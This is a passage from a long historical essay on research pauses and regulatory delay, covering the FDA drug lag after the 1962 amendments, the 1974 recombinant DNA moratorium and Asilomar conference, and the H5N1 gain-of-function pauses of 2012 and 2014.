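The best-known attack on the amendments came eleven years later, in Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman fitted a statistical model to the years before it. The model predicted introductions mainly from the size of the prescription market and the number of drugs already available. For the years after the law, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole decline to the amendments. Fifteen annual observations are limited evidence for that conclusion. Introductions had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed,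 and his conclusion depends on the model's forecast that they would have recovered. A comparison with Britain gives him some independent support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971.

Peltzman then estimated that consumers missed $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and paid about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. In return, on generous assumptions, they avoided wasting $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, though he thought this figure should be more than halved because doctors learn from experience. The net loss equalled a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on all drug purchases.

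His most damaging claim was that the FDA had not screened out bad drugs in particular, so an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. One of his own tables is weak evidence against this. Based on evaluations by the American Medical Association's experts, 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960 to 1962 could be classed as ineffective or unproven, compared with only 2 of 94 from 1964 to 1970.

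In *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (1973), the pharmacologist William Wardell reported that nearly four times as many drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States between 1962 and 1971. This gap became known as the "drug lag". The Cato Institute, a think tank critical of regulation, notes that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept becoming available in Britain.

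Few Americans noticed the delay. When Wardell and Lasagna surveyed doctors in Rochester, New York, only 6 of 45 in the relevant specialties had heard of salbutamol, which British experts had come to prefer for the kind of asthma patient they were asked about.

Critics argue that regulators wait too long largely because the harm from delay is hard to see. The economist Milton Friedman argued in *Newsweek* in January 1973 that an official who approves another thalidomide will be on every front page, while the people who die because a drug was not approved will never know whom to blame. Wardell and Lasagna argued that even a conscientious regulator would see a drug's hazards more clearly than its benefits, because doctors and agencies collected reports of harm but nobody had a comparable way to measure total benefit.

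Kelsey's career fits the argument. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August 1962 for not approving thalidomide, and it is hard to imagine a president giving one to a reviewer for approving a good drug a year early. But Kelsey also described companies, Congress and the public pressing the agency to approve drugs, and Merrell pressed her hard for more than a year.

### A worked trade-off

Waiting saves lives on balance if

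$$q \times H > D \times B$$

where *q* is the chance that the extra testing catches a dangerous drug, *H* the number of people that drug would have killed, *D* the length of the delay in years, and *B* the number of lives per year that the good drugs held up with it would have saved.

Suppose twenty drugs each need two more years of testing. One would kill 4,000 people, about as many as thalidomide did if 40 per cent of 10,000 affected babies died. The other nineteen are safe, and each would save 50 lives a year.

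- If the tests are certain to catch the bad drug, waiting saves 4,000 lives and costs 19 × 50 × 2 = 1,900.
- If they have only an even chance of catching it, waiting saves 2,000 lives on average and costs the same 1,900, so there is almost nothing in it.
- If the tests are certain to catch it but two of the sound drugs would each save 740 lives a year, the cost rises to 4,660 and waiting does more harm than good.

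The figure of 740 comes from a dispute over the sleeping pill nitrazepam, which reached Britain five years before the United States. Econlib reports Wardell's estimate that more than 3,700 Americans, or 740 a year, may have died because they took less safe drugs during the delay. This is one critic's estimate, and few new drugs could save so many people, but a handful of very good drugs can account for most of the total.

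The calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the thousands of children who survived thalidomide with severe disabilities. It also assumes that someone can tell beforehand which drugs will save lives and which will do harm. In April 1961 Merrell was promoting thalidomide as a drug that people could not easily kill themselves with, the same property that later made the delay in approving nitrazepam look so harmful. Given the evidence she had then, Kelsey could have mistaken thalidomide for one of the drugs that save 740 lives a year.

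Peltzman attempted a fuller version of this comparison in a larger study. According to Reason's summary, the study considered the benefit of preventing a thalidomide-like disaster through two years of further testing. He concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the amendments look worse.

### Later findings and the defenders' answers

*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that drugs available in both Britain and the United States still reached the United States an average of 1.9 years later, with no improvement over that decade. *The drug lag issue* (1992), a literature review, reports that most studies placed the United States, Sweden and Norway among the slow countries, and Britain and West Germany among the quickest.

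In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, and by the 2000s many new drugs reached American patients first. Companies still had to prove safety and effectiveness, so at least part of the old lag came from how the FDA was staffed and run rather than from the requirement itself. Wardell and Lasagna had written in the 1970s that the losses did not show the law was at fault and might come from how officials applied it.

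*Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the economy. The manufacturers still tested those vaccines on tens of thousands of people first, but saved time by overlapping stages that companies normally carry out one after another. The case therefore supports faster testing more than it supports selling drugs before testing them.

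Defenders of the system can also object that Peltzman inferred the value of new drugs largely from what buyers paid, even though Congress had acted on the belief that doctors and patients could not judge a drug's effectiveness for themselves. He answered that demand for new drugs did not collapse as doctors gained experience with them. That is weaker evidence than a controlled trial, since a patient who would have recovered anyway may credit the drug. Trials also improved after 1962. Kelsey had been shocked by the quality of the early ones, and Wardell and Lasagna counted the higher standards among the law's obvious benefits.

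Britain's quicker approvals carried risks too. In the 1960s it suffered an epidemic of asthma deaths that some researchers linked to a strong form of the drug isoproterenol, which no company had applied to sell in the United States. Wardell and Lasagna admit that British monitoring failed, and that heeding an Australian warning three years earlier could have saved lives. But they argue that the drug was old and that testing before sale could not reliably have detected harm from overuse. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that new drugs cause few deaths. In one, Shapiro and colleagues followed more than 6,000 patients and found that only 2 of 27 deaths from treatment involved a new or recent drug.

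### Why a standing delay can work for drugs

The main reason is that a drug harms the people who take it, or the children they are carrying, so researchers can test it on a few consenting patients and stop if it goes wrong. Even a disastrous trial of fifty people does not harm the wider public. Merrell's trial, with its 20,000 patients and missing records, did not contain the harm in this way. Trials in the United States came to do so largely because of the rules that followed.

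The FDA can also ask for another trial if the first is too small or badly designed. Its reviewers can learn from thousands of past approvals and withdrawals, whereas the physicists who worked on atmospheric ignition had no earlier cases. A company whose drug is refused also knows roughly what it has to show to get approval.

Finally, one agency can refuse a drug for the whole country. If several reviewers had each been able to license thalidomide in 1960, Merrell would have needed to convince only the most optimistic one. The FDA's authority ends at the border, however, so thalidomide could injure thousands of children in other countries while Kelsey was still reviewing Merrell's application.

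A refusal need not be permanent either. In 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy. The New York Review of Books describes a speaker for the survivors who supported temporary approval, provided that only certified doctors prescribed the drug and someone was accountable for any new victims. American patients take the drug under a programme that checks for pregnancy. Vargesson reports that thalidomide has injured a new generation of children in Brazil, where leprosy is more common and patients have shared their tablets.

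## Recombinant DNA: the moratorium of 1974 and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s, a biologist who wanted to join a virus's genes to a bacterium's needed only the materials and a grant, while an American drug company needed the FDA's approval before it could sell a drug. When some researchers began to worry about such experiments, only the researchers themselves could stop the work quickly. In July 1974, eleven of them asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and the moratorium lasted about seven months. According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, this was the first time scientists had voluntarily adopted a moratorium on experiments in a new field.

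Scientists ended the moratorium in February 1975 at a conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. They had not shown that the experiments were safe, but they agreed on how much protection each kind needed while they found out.

### The experiment that Berg put off

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a virus to carry genes into animal cells. He chose SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40's DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. She would then put the hybrid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would make many copies of the viral genes for her to study.

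In June 1971 Mertz described the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. One of her teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg on 28 June to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a strain carrying a tumour virus's genes might get out of the laboratory and into people. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes him as calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, after these events.

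SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccine, so there was already some evidence about its effects on people. By 1973 the several million people who had received the vaccine showed no change in their cancer rates, though nobody had yet searched thoroughly. This was reassuring about the virus, but less so about a gut bacterium that might go on copying the virus's genes for years.

Berg at first saw no real danger. But after consulting colleagues, he could not be certain that his own staff were safe, and by the end of 1971 he had postponed putting the DNA into bacteria. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that he had never planned to do this deliberately. That is hard to reconcile with *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), which shows that Mertz's project aimed to copy SV40 genes in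 *E. coli*.

Mertz missed a discovery because of the delay. In 1972 she and Ronald Davis found that the enzyme EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends when it cuts DNA, and that these ends will join to any other DNA cut with the same enzyme. She used it to make SV40 hybrids very efficiently, but told a meeting that August that she had sterilized them instead of putting them into bacteria. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used EcoRI to join two bacterial plasmids and had *E. coli* copy the result. The technique therefore advanced even though one laboratory had held back its experiment. Yi points out that Cohen and Boyer had this opportunity because work on tumour viruses had been suspended.

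### From the Gordon Conference to the Berg letter

Berg also arranged a meeting at Asilomar in January 1973, where about 100 scientists discussed the hazards of tumour viruses. Francis Black of Yale said that the loss of five or ten lives might be small compared with the number that cancer research could save. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the work and no share in its rewards.

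In June 1973 Boyer described the new results at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire, and two younger researchers asked the chairs for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the remaining participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to its president, warning of new kinds of viruses "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and suggesting a committee to study the problem.

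The academy asked Berg to lead it. By then he had reason to doubt that private restraint was enough. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, he was "really shocked" that some of the scientists asking for plasmids wanted to do the same kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up. This was an example, in a small field, of the unilateralist's curse, in which an experiment that most scientists would avoid can still go ahead if one of them is willing to do it.

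Berg met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. The result was *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), usually called the Berg letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. Cohen, Boyer and Watson were among the eleven who signed. They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

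- Type 1 was making new plasmids that might give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, when those strains did not already have it. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless the combination already existed in nature.
- Type 2 was linking DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid or the DNA of another virus.

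The moratorium did not cover experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, so accounts in which all recombinant DNA research stopped are wrong. The signers asked only that scientists weigh these experiments carefully, because many animal cells contain DNA resembling that of tumour viruses. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

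The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The moratorium would last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate methods for preventing the spread of the new molecules. The second condition was very important because it allowed the moratorium to end while the hazards were still unknown.

The National Library of Medicine says the moratorium was "universally observed", and no historian quoted here reports a breach. Some people gave up work in progress. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged to stop type 1 experiments he was already doing and sent colleagues hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum urging tighter restrictions. But nobody inspected laboratories, so the claim of perfect compliance rests on the absence of complaints. The claim is weakest for secret work. In those years the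 Soviet Union was setting up a hidden weapons programme whose aims included engineering antibiotic-resistant germs, a type 1 experiment.

### Four days at Asilomar

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. About 150 scientists attended, some 90 from the United States and 60 from twelve other countries, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists who agreed to publish nothing until the conference ended. Berg made the final decision on whom to invite.

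Three working groups had drafted recommendations, and they disagreed about how cautious to be. The plasmid group proposed an elaborate classification of experiments, with rules for each class. The animal-virus group concluded in two pages that most work could proceed under existing rules for moderately dangerous tumour viruses. One member, Andrew Lewis, dissented and wanted to wait for safer carriers of the DNA. The third group, on DNA from animals and other higher organisms, placed every "shotgun" experiment in its highest hazard class. In these experiments, researchers put random fragments of an organism's whole DNA into bacteria without knowing what the fragments contain.

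Few of these judgments rested on data. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the plasmid group which of them had handled germs that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. The deeper difficulty, Fredrickson notes, was that the experiments people most wanted to forbid were the ones that would eventually supply the answers.

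Watson called for ending the moratorium without adopting the plasmid group's categories of restriction. Maxine Singer of the NIH, who had co-signed the Gordon Conference letter, immediately asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a movement he had helped start. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, then asked whether anyone believed the work could be done with absolutely no hazard. That afternoon he led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria and plasmids weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A group of virus specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer virus on paper by morning.

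On the third evening the lawyers spoke about negligence and strict liability, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this prospect made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement. The organizers wrote a draft overnight. On the last morning Berg took votes section by section, starting with Brenner's proposal to end the pause and let work proceed with appropriate safeguards. By noon he had called for a show of hands on the whole statement, and only four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a text without seeing its wording.

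The moratorium had lasted seven months from the letter's publication. The next day, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded research.

### Matching the protection to the hazard

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) conceded that estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first". The participants could not agree on how likely any disaster was. The organizers asked them to agree only on a rough ranking of experiments and on the principle that containment should match the estimated risk. People who thought the danger negligible and people who thought it grave could both accept this, especially since the statement called for strict initial standards that would be revised as knowledge improved.

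| Level | Laboratory | Bacteria and carriers | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection | Existing ones | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes fine droplets | Existing ones, until safer ones are ready | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
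| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Strains much less able to multiply outside | Shotgun experiments with DNA from mammals or birds |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or burned exhaust air | Rigorously tested strains whose growth stays in the laboratory | The more dangerous work with disease-causing bacteria |

Researchers could partly substitute safer bacteria for stricter laboratory containment. For example, a purified piece of DNA from a virus that does not cause cancer needed a moderate-risk laboratory with existing bacteria, but only a low-risk one once safer bacteria became available. This gave researchers who wanted to do these experiments a reason to develop weaker strains.

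The moratorium continued for some experiments. Berg and colleagues asked scientists not to clone toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and not to grow more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

The NIH turned the scheme into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. The four physical levels ran from P1, which was ordinary good practice, to P4, which required air locks and showers. Of the three biological levels, EK1 meant using the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 required an altered K-12 of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding tests in animals to confirm that survival rate.

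Physical and biological containment multiply each other's protection. A dense culture holds around a billion bacteria per millilitre, so 10 litres hold about 10¹³. Suppose an accident releases one in a million of them, or 10 million bacteria. If they are an EK2 strain, of which one in 100 million survives, the expected number of survivors is 0.1. This calculation holds only if the two barriers fail independently, and they may not, because someone careless enough to spill a culture may also have used the wrong strain.

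Curtiss built the first EK2 strain, which took him much longer than the optimists at Asilomar had hoped. His bacteria needed a nutrient that the human gut does not supply, and bile killed them. The NIH certified the strain in 1976, after the moratorium had ended. During the moratorium, nobody had a working method of containment that met the letter's condition for ending it, but the conference accepted a promising design for one.

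The guidelines were not legally binding. The NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored them, which was a serious threat to universities but not to companies spending their own money. The best-known breach occurred at Boyer's university, during the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi reports that Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher, used a plasmid that he believed was approved but that the NIH had not yet certified. The breach became known in 1977, when a rumour reached the university's administrators and a journalist.

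### The citizens of Cambridge, Massachusetts

In the summer of 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA work that needed P3 containment, the second-highest level. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, feared a plague, and scientists argued publicly on both sides. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to all P3 and P4 work in the city, and it later extended the halt. Unlike the first moratorium, this one came from people outside the field, but it gets less attention.

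The council referred the question to a new Cambridge Experimentation Review Board made up of residents. They included a public health nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor, according to an opinion piece (Observer, 2026). After months of hearings, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council made the rules binding on everyone in the city, including private companies. This contradicts the National Library of Medicine's statement that no legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, though the statement is correct about Congress.

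In a 1977 letter to a colleague in Washington State (*Letter from Maxine Singer to Milton P. Gordon*), Singer warned of the complications that would follow if each town made its own rules for recombinant DNA research, but she wanted the NIH guidelines to cover all such research.

In an academic study, the historian Robin Scheffler (2025) argues that the local rules helped commercial biotechnology in the Boston area rather than hindering it. MIT News' *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) gives a shorter account. Observer goes further, saying that clear rules made Cambridge the industry's "obvious home". This is plausible, since companies knew what they had to do and residents had already debated the issue. But Harvard, MIT and their graduates would have attracted companies under many different rules. The episode is better evidence that strict local rules did not drive the industry away than that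 they created it.

### What the later experiments found

Scientists relaxed the guidelines as three kinds of evidence accumulated.

In 1977 specialists in gut infections met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether a stray gene could turn the laboratory bacterium K-12 into an epidemic germ. A bacterium needs many traits at once to cause such a disease, including the ability to settle in the gut, and K-12 had been growing in laboratories since the 1920s. The meeting led scientists to conclude that this conversion was not a serious hazard. Anderson and another British researcher had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, but Fredrickson says the debate there moved too fast for people to absorb it.

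A discovery in basic biology gave further reassurance. In 1977, two years after Asilomar, researchers found that animal genes contain interrupting stretches of DNA, which animal cells remove from the working copy of a gene. Bacteria cannot remove these stretches, so most animal genes in random fragments would not make a working protein in *E. coli*.

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test, which Fredrickson calls the "polyoma experiment" in his memoir. With Mark Israel and Hardy Chan, they inserted the entire DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli*, which the Berg letter had asked scientists to put off doing. They chose polyoma because a tiny dose infects a mouse and the virus is not known to infect people. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they fed the bacteria to mice or injected the mice with them, then looked for signs of infection.

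In results published in 1979, the team reported that mice given bacteria carrying the viral DNA in a plasmid did not become infected. When the team instead used a bacterial virus carrying two joined copies of polyoma's DNA, it did get some infections, but much less readily than with polyoma itself. The viral genes were therefore far less dangerous in bacteria than in the virus that cancer researchers already handled.

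The experiment answered Pollack's objection about as directly as possible without using human subjects. However, it covered only one virus in one animal, and critics argued that the few infections deserved more attention. The Falmouth meeting was also limited because it dealt mainly with epidemics, and a bacterium can harm a technician who swallows it even if it doesn't spread from person to person. Susan Wright's history, *Molecular Politics*, discusses these risk meetings in a chapter called "Defusing the Controversy: The Politics of Risk Assessment".

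The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978, and by about 1982 it left most of the remaining oversight to committees at each institution. Almost none of the new evidence on the risk dates from the seven-month moratorium. The moratorium gave researchers time to agree on containment, which then allowed them to do the experiments that measured the risk.

### Whether the caution was excessive

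Nobody has traced an epidemic or a cancer to the experiments that worried the signers in 1974. Watson, who was one of them, came to regard the alarm as needless and regretted his part in it. The signers had acknowledged in their letter that nobody had demonstrated a risk, and Watson opposed the restrictions in February 1975, before most of the reassuring evidence existed. He therefore seems to have changed his mind more about who should carry the burden of proof than about the facts.

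The long safe record is good evidence that the danger from most of these experiments was small. The early precautions may explain why nothing went wrong in the first few years, but they are a poor explanation of the decades since. Laboratories all over the world now do most of this work with ordinary precautions, and companies grow engineered bacteria in tanks far larger than 10 litres to make drugs such as insulin. If the original hazards had been large, they should have shown up after the rules were relaxed.

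It does not follow that the scientists of 1974 should have known this. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge of the conference must ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits, because the participants knew of neither. They had to weigh a delay of some months to two classes of experiment against possible harm from something that could copy itself and that nobody could recall. By the reasoning about expected loss, even a small probability of that harm would have justified such a short and limited pause.

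The guidelines are harder to defend on the same grounds. They lasted years longer, and many researchers had to find scarce high-containment laboratories for work that turned out to be harmless. The sceptics have a better case against how slowly the rules were relaxed between 1976 and 1979 than against the moratorium. Berg thought the early caution may have contributed much to the technology's success. But *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that he did not want to answer when an interviewer asked whether he regretted raising the alarm.

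### Judges of their own field

Critics have also objected that the scientists at Asilomar were deciding about their own work. During the conference, the activist group Science for the People, whose members included molecular biologists, circulated an open letter in which it argued that the molecular biology community could not regulate the technology wisely alone and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and the control of research, but did not invite him.

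Few people at Asilomar knew that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. The application, filed with a one-year deadline about to expire, named Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. Berg knew about it, and Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's finding that he feared publicity about the patent might derail the discussion of safety. Stanford later argued that it could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. This does not show that Cohen or Boyer broke the moratorium, but participants deciding how tightly to restrict a technique had good reason to want to know who hoped to license it. Cohen refused to discuss the matter when a co-author asked him at the conference.

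The organizers had a case for a closed meeting, because only people who worked with plasmids and viruses could say which experiments were feasible or how to cripple a bacterium. The organizers still let in journalists and lawyers, and they adopted rules stricter than many participants wanted for their own laboratories. The Cambridge board later heard both sides and settled on nearly the same safeguards. That supports the scientists' judgment on laboratory safety, the question the board had to answer.

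In his opening remarks, David Baltimore, one of the organizers, excluded military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings, the latter because it raised ethical and political questions that could obscure the technical discussion. Narrowing the agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but the participants never returned to the larger questions as a group. The omission of weapons looks worse in retrospect, given the Soviet biological weapons programme. Containment rules do not help with such a programme, because they assume that a laboratory wants to keep its organisms inside. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference, and one told the closing session that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community.

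Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to scientific self-regulation more than any of its rules, and that people now treat the meeting as a "near-mythic" model. They invoke it even for technologies as remote as AI. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* notes that in AI, company heads have taken the role that academic scientists had at Asilomar.

### Asilomar again in 2025

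In February 2025, fifty years after the conference, the historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy brought 300 people from six continents to Asilomar for four days, as the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* recounts. The programme was much broader than in 1975 and included biological weapons, AI, the release of engineered organisms outside the laboratory, and mirror life.

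The participants drafted separate statements called "entreaties" instead of voting on a single set of rules, and each person decided afterwards which ones to sign. They did not call for a general moratorium. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that at least 30 participants had to sign an entreaty before the organizers would publish it. A proposal could therefore be published with the support of a tenth of those present, whereas in 1975 Berg had asked everyone in the room to vote on one text.

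## Dangerous-virus experiments: the stops of 2012 and 2014

In 2011 two laboratories, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. If it began to spread easily between people and kept even a fraction of its deadliness, it could cause a terrible pandemic.

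Scientists call this gain-of-function research. The term covers any research that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and most of it endangers nobody. The dispute is about the few experiments that might make a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. The virus could escape by accident, or the research could help someone build a weapon.

Unlike with recombinant DNA, nobody doubted how the harm would happen. Flu had caused four pandemics since 1918, and laboratory workers in Asia had caught SARS, another viral respiratory disease, at work in 2003 and 2004. But nobody knew how the altered viruses would behave in people, and researchers could not ethically test this.

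### Sixty days that became a year

The American government first tried to keep the details of the two studies secret. On 20 December 2011, it asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions and leave out what others would need to repeat the work, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012). The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel on research that people could misuse, had advised this.

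A month later, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium. It had 39 signers, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP's news service at the University of Minnesota. They agreed to stop research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012), experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Most H5N1 research fell outside the moratorium, although Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* describes it as a moratorium on H5N1 research.

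*The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research*, a 2012 article that called for the work to resume, says the moratorium was meant to give researchers time to explain the work's benefits and the precautions they already took. That is an odd purpose for a safety moratorium, because researchers could fulfil it without anyone learning anything new about the risk.

When the 60 days ran out, the researchers extended the moratorium so that governments could review safety and security conditions. The NSABB reversed its advice after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full in May and June, while the experiments were still on hold. In July, GBH's *Bird flu researchers to meet about research moratorium* (2012) reported that scientists disagreed about what should happen next.

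The moratorium ended in January 2013, a year after it began. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues wrote that its aims had been "met in some countries and are close to being met in others". The United States had not yet met them, and the scientists asked researchers working there or with US funding to keep waiting. A month later, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued rules for funding this kind of H5N1 research. Many of the scientists who declared the moratorium over had also started it, and some wanted to do the experiments.

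### The funding pause of October 2014

Accidents outside gain-of-function research led to the second stop. In 2014 staff at federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu (Steenhuysen, 2017, *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*). The accidents made it harder to believe that well-equipped laboratories could reliably contain a virus.

On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). MERS is a severe respiratory disease that was then causing outbreaks in the Middle East. The government also encouraged privately funded laboratories to stop such work, but could not compel them.

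The pause did not cover computer modelling or work on isolated genes. Researchers could also keep tracking and testing natural viruses, unless they expected the work to make the viruses more dangerous. In answers published that November, the U.S. Government said that work under contract had stopped, but that it had only asked scientists with existing grants to stop theirs. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

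NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. By the end of the pause, NIH director Francis Collins put the number halted at 21 and said the agency had made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Almost half the projects therefore went ahead before the government had decided whether such work was acceptable.

The 2014 pause was to end when the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research after a "robust and broad deliberative process", and nobody was required to show that the risk was small. The government planned six months of deliberation and three months of drafting, but the pause lasted 38 months.

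### Estimates millions of times apart

While the government deliberated, scientists published very different estimates of the danger. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby argued for a moratorium in a 2014 article. They started from records in which about 0.2 per cent of American high-containment laboratories reported an infected worker each year. They estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one such infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories did the work for ten years, the chance would be about 1 to 10 per cent.

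In a 2015 reply, Fouchier estimated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. This rate was at least three million times lower than the estimate he was replying to. He argued that the general records did not apply to a purpose-built laboratory with vaccinated staff, antiviral drugs and quarantine arrangements.

Both methods have weaknesses. The records covered many kinds of laboratory and germ, so they may overstate the risk in a particularly careful laboratory. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution in turn, which is reliable only if the precautions rarely fail together and somebody has measured how well each works. Ord and colleagues' point about collider safety arguments also applies. The chance that Fouchier's argument contained a serious mistake was far greater than one in 33 billion, so his figure could not be the overall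 probability of a pandemic.

NIH commissioned a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, completed in 2016, ran to more than 1,000 pages but did not settle the dispute. The firm found that too little was known about human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone, so it mainly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than a natural strain. But a virus twice as risky as a natural strain might still be quite safe or far too dangerous, depending on how risky the natural strain is. Each side could also dispute the comparisons, because they depended on assumptions about how altered viruses would spread among people.

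The NSABB used the assessment in its May 2016 recommendations. The board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks.

### The framework of December 2017

On 19 December 2017 HHS published a framework for deciding whether to fund research on "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", meaning pathogens that are probably very transmissible and virulent and that someone has made more so. NIH ended the funding pause the same day with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) describes the framework as a condition for lifting the pause. A panel of experts would examine a proposal's safety, ethics, risks and benefits before HHS considered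 it.

Collins said the framework was not a major change, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Experts quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* welcomed the framework but said it left important questions open, including how to publish results responsibly.

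In February 2019 *Science* reported that the reviewers had approved flu experiments by both Kawaoka and Fouchier. The government had not announced the approvals. Critics of the work had no chance to object before the decision and could not see how the reviewers had weighed the benefits against the risks.

### Preparedness against the risk of causing a pandemic

Supporters of the research point out that H5N1 is evolving in nature whether or not anyone studies it. If scientists know which changes help it spread among mammals, health officials can watch for them in natural strains and start work on a vaccine early. Fouchier and colleagues called the experiments essential for pandemic preparedness. On this view, holding the research back is itself dangerous, as slow approval of good drugs was.

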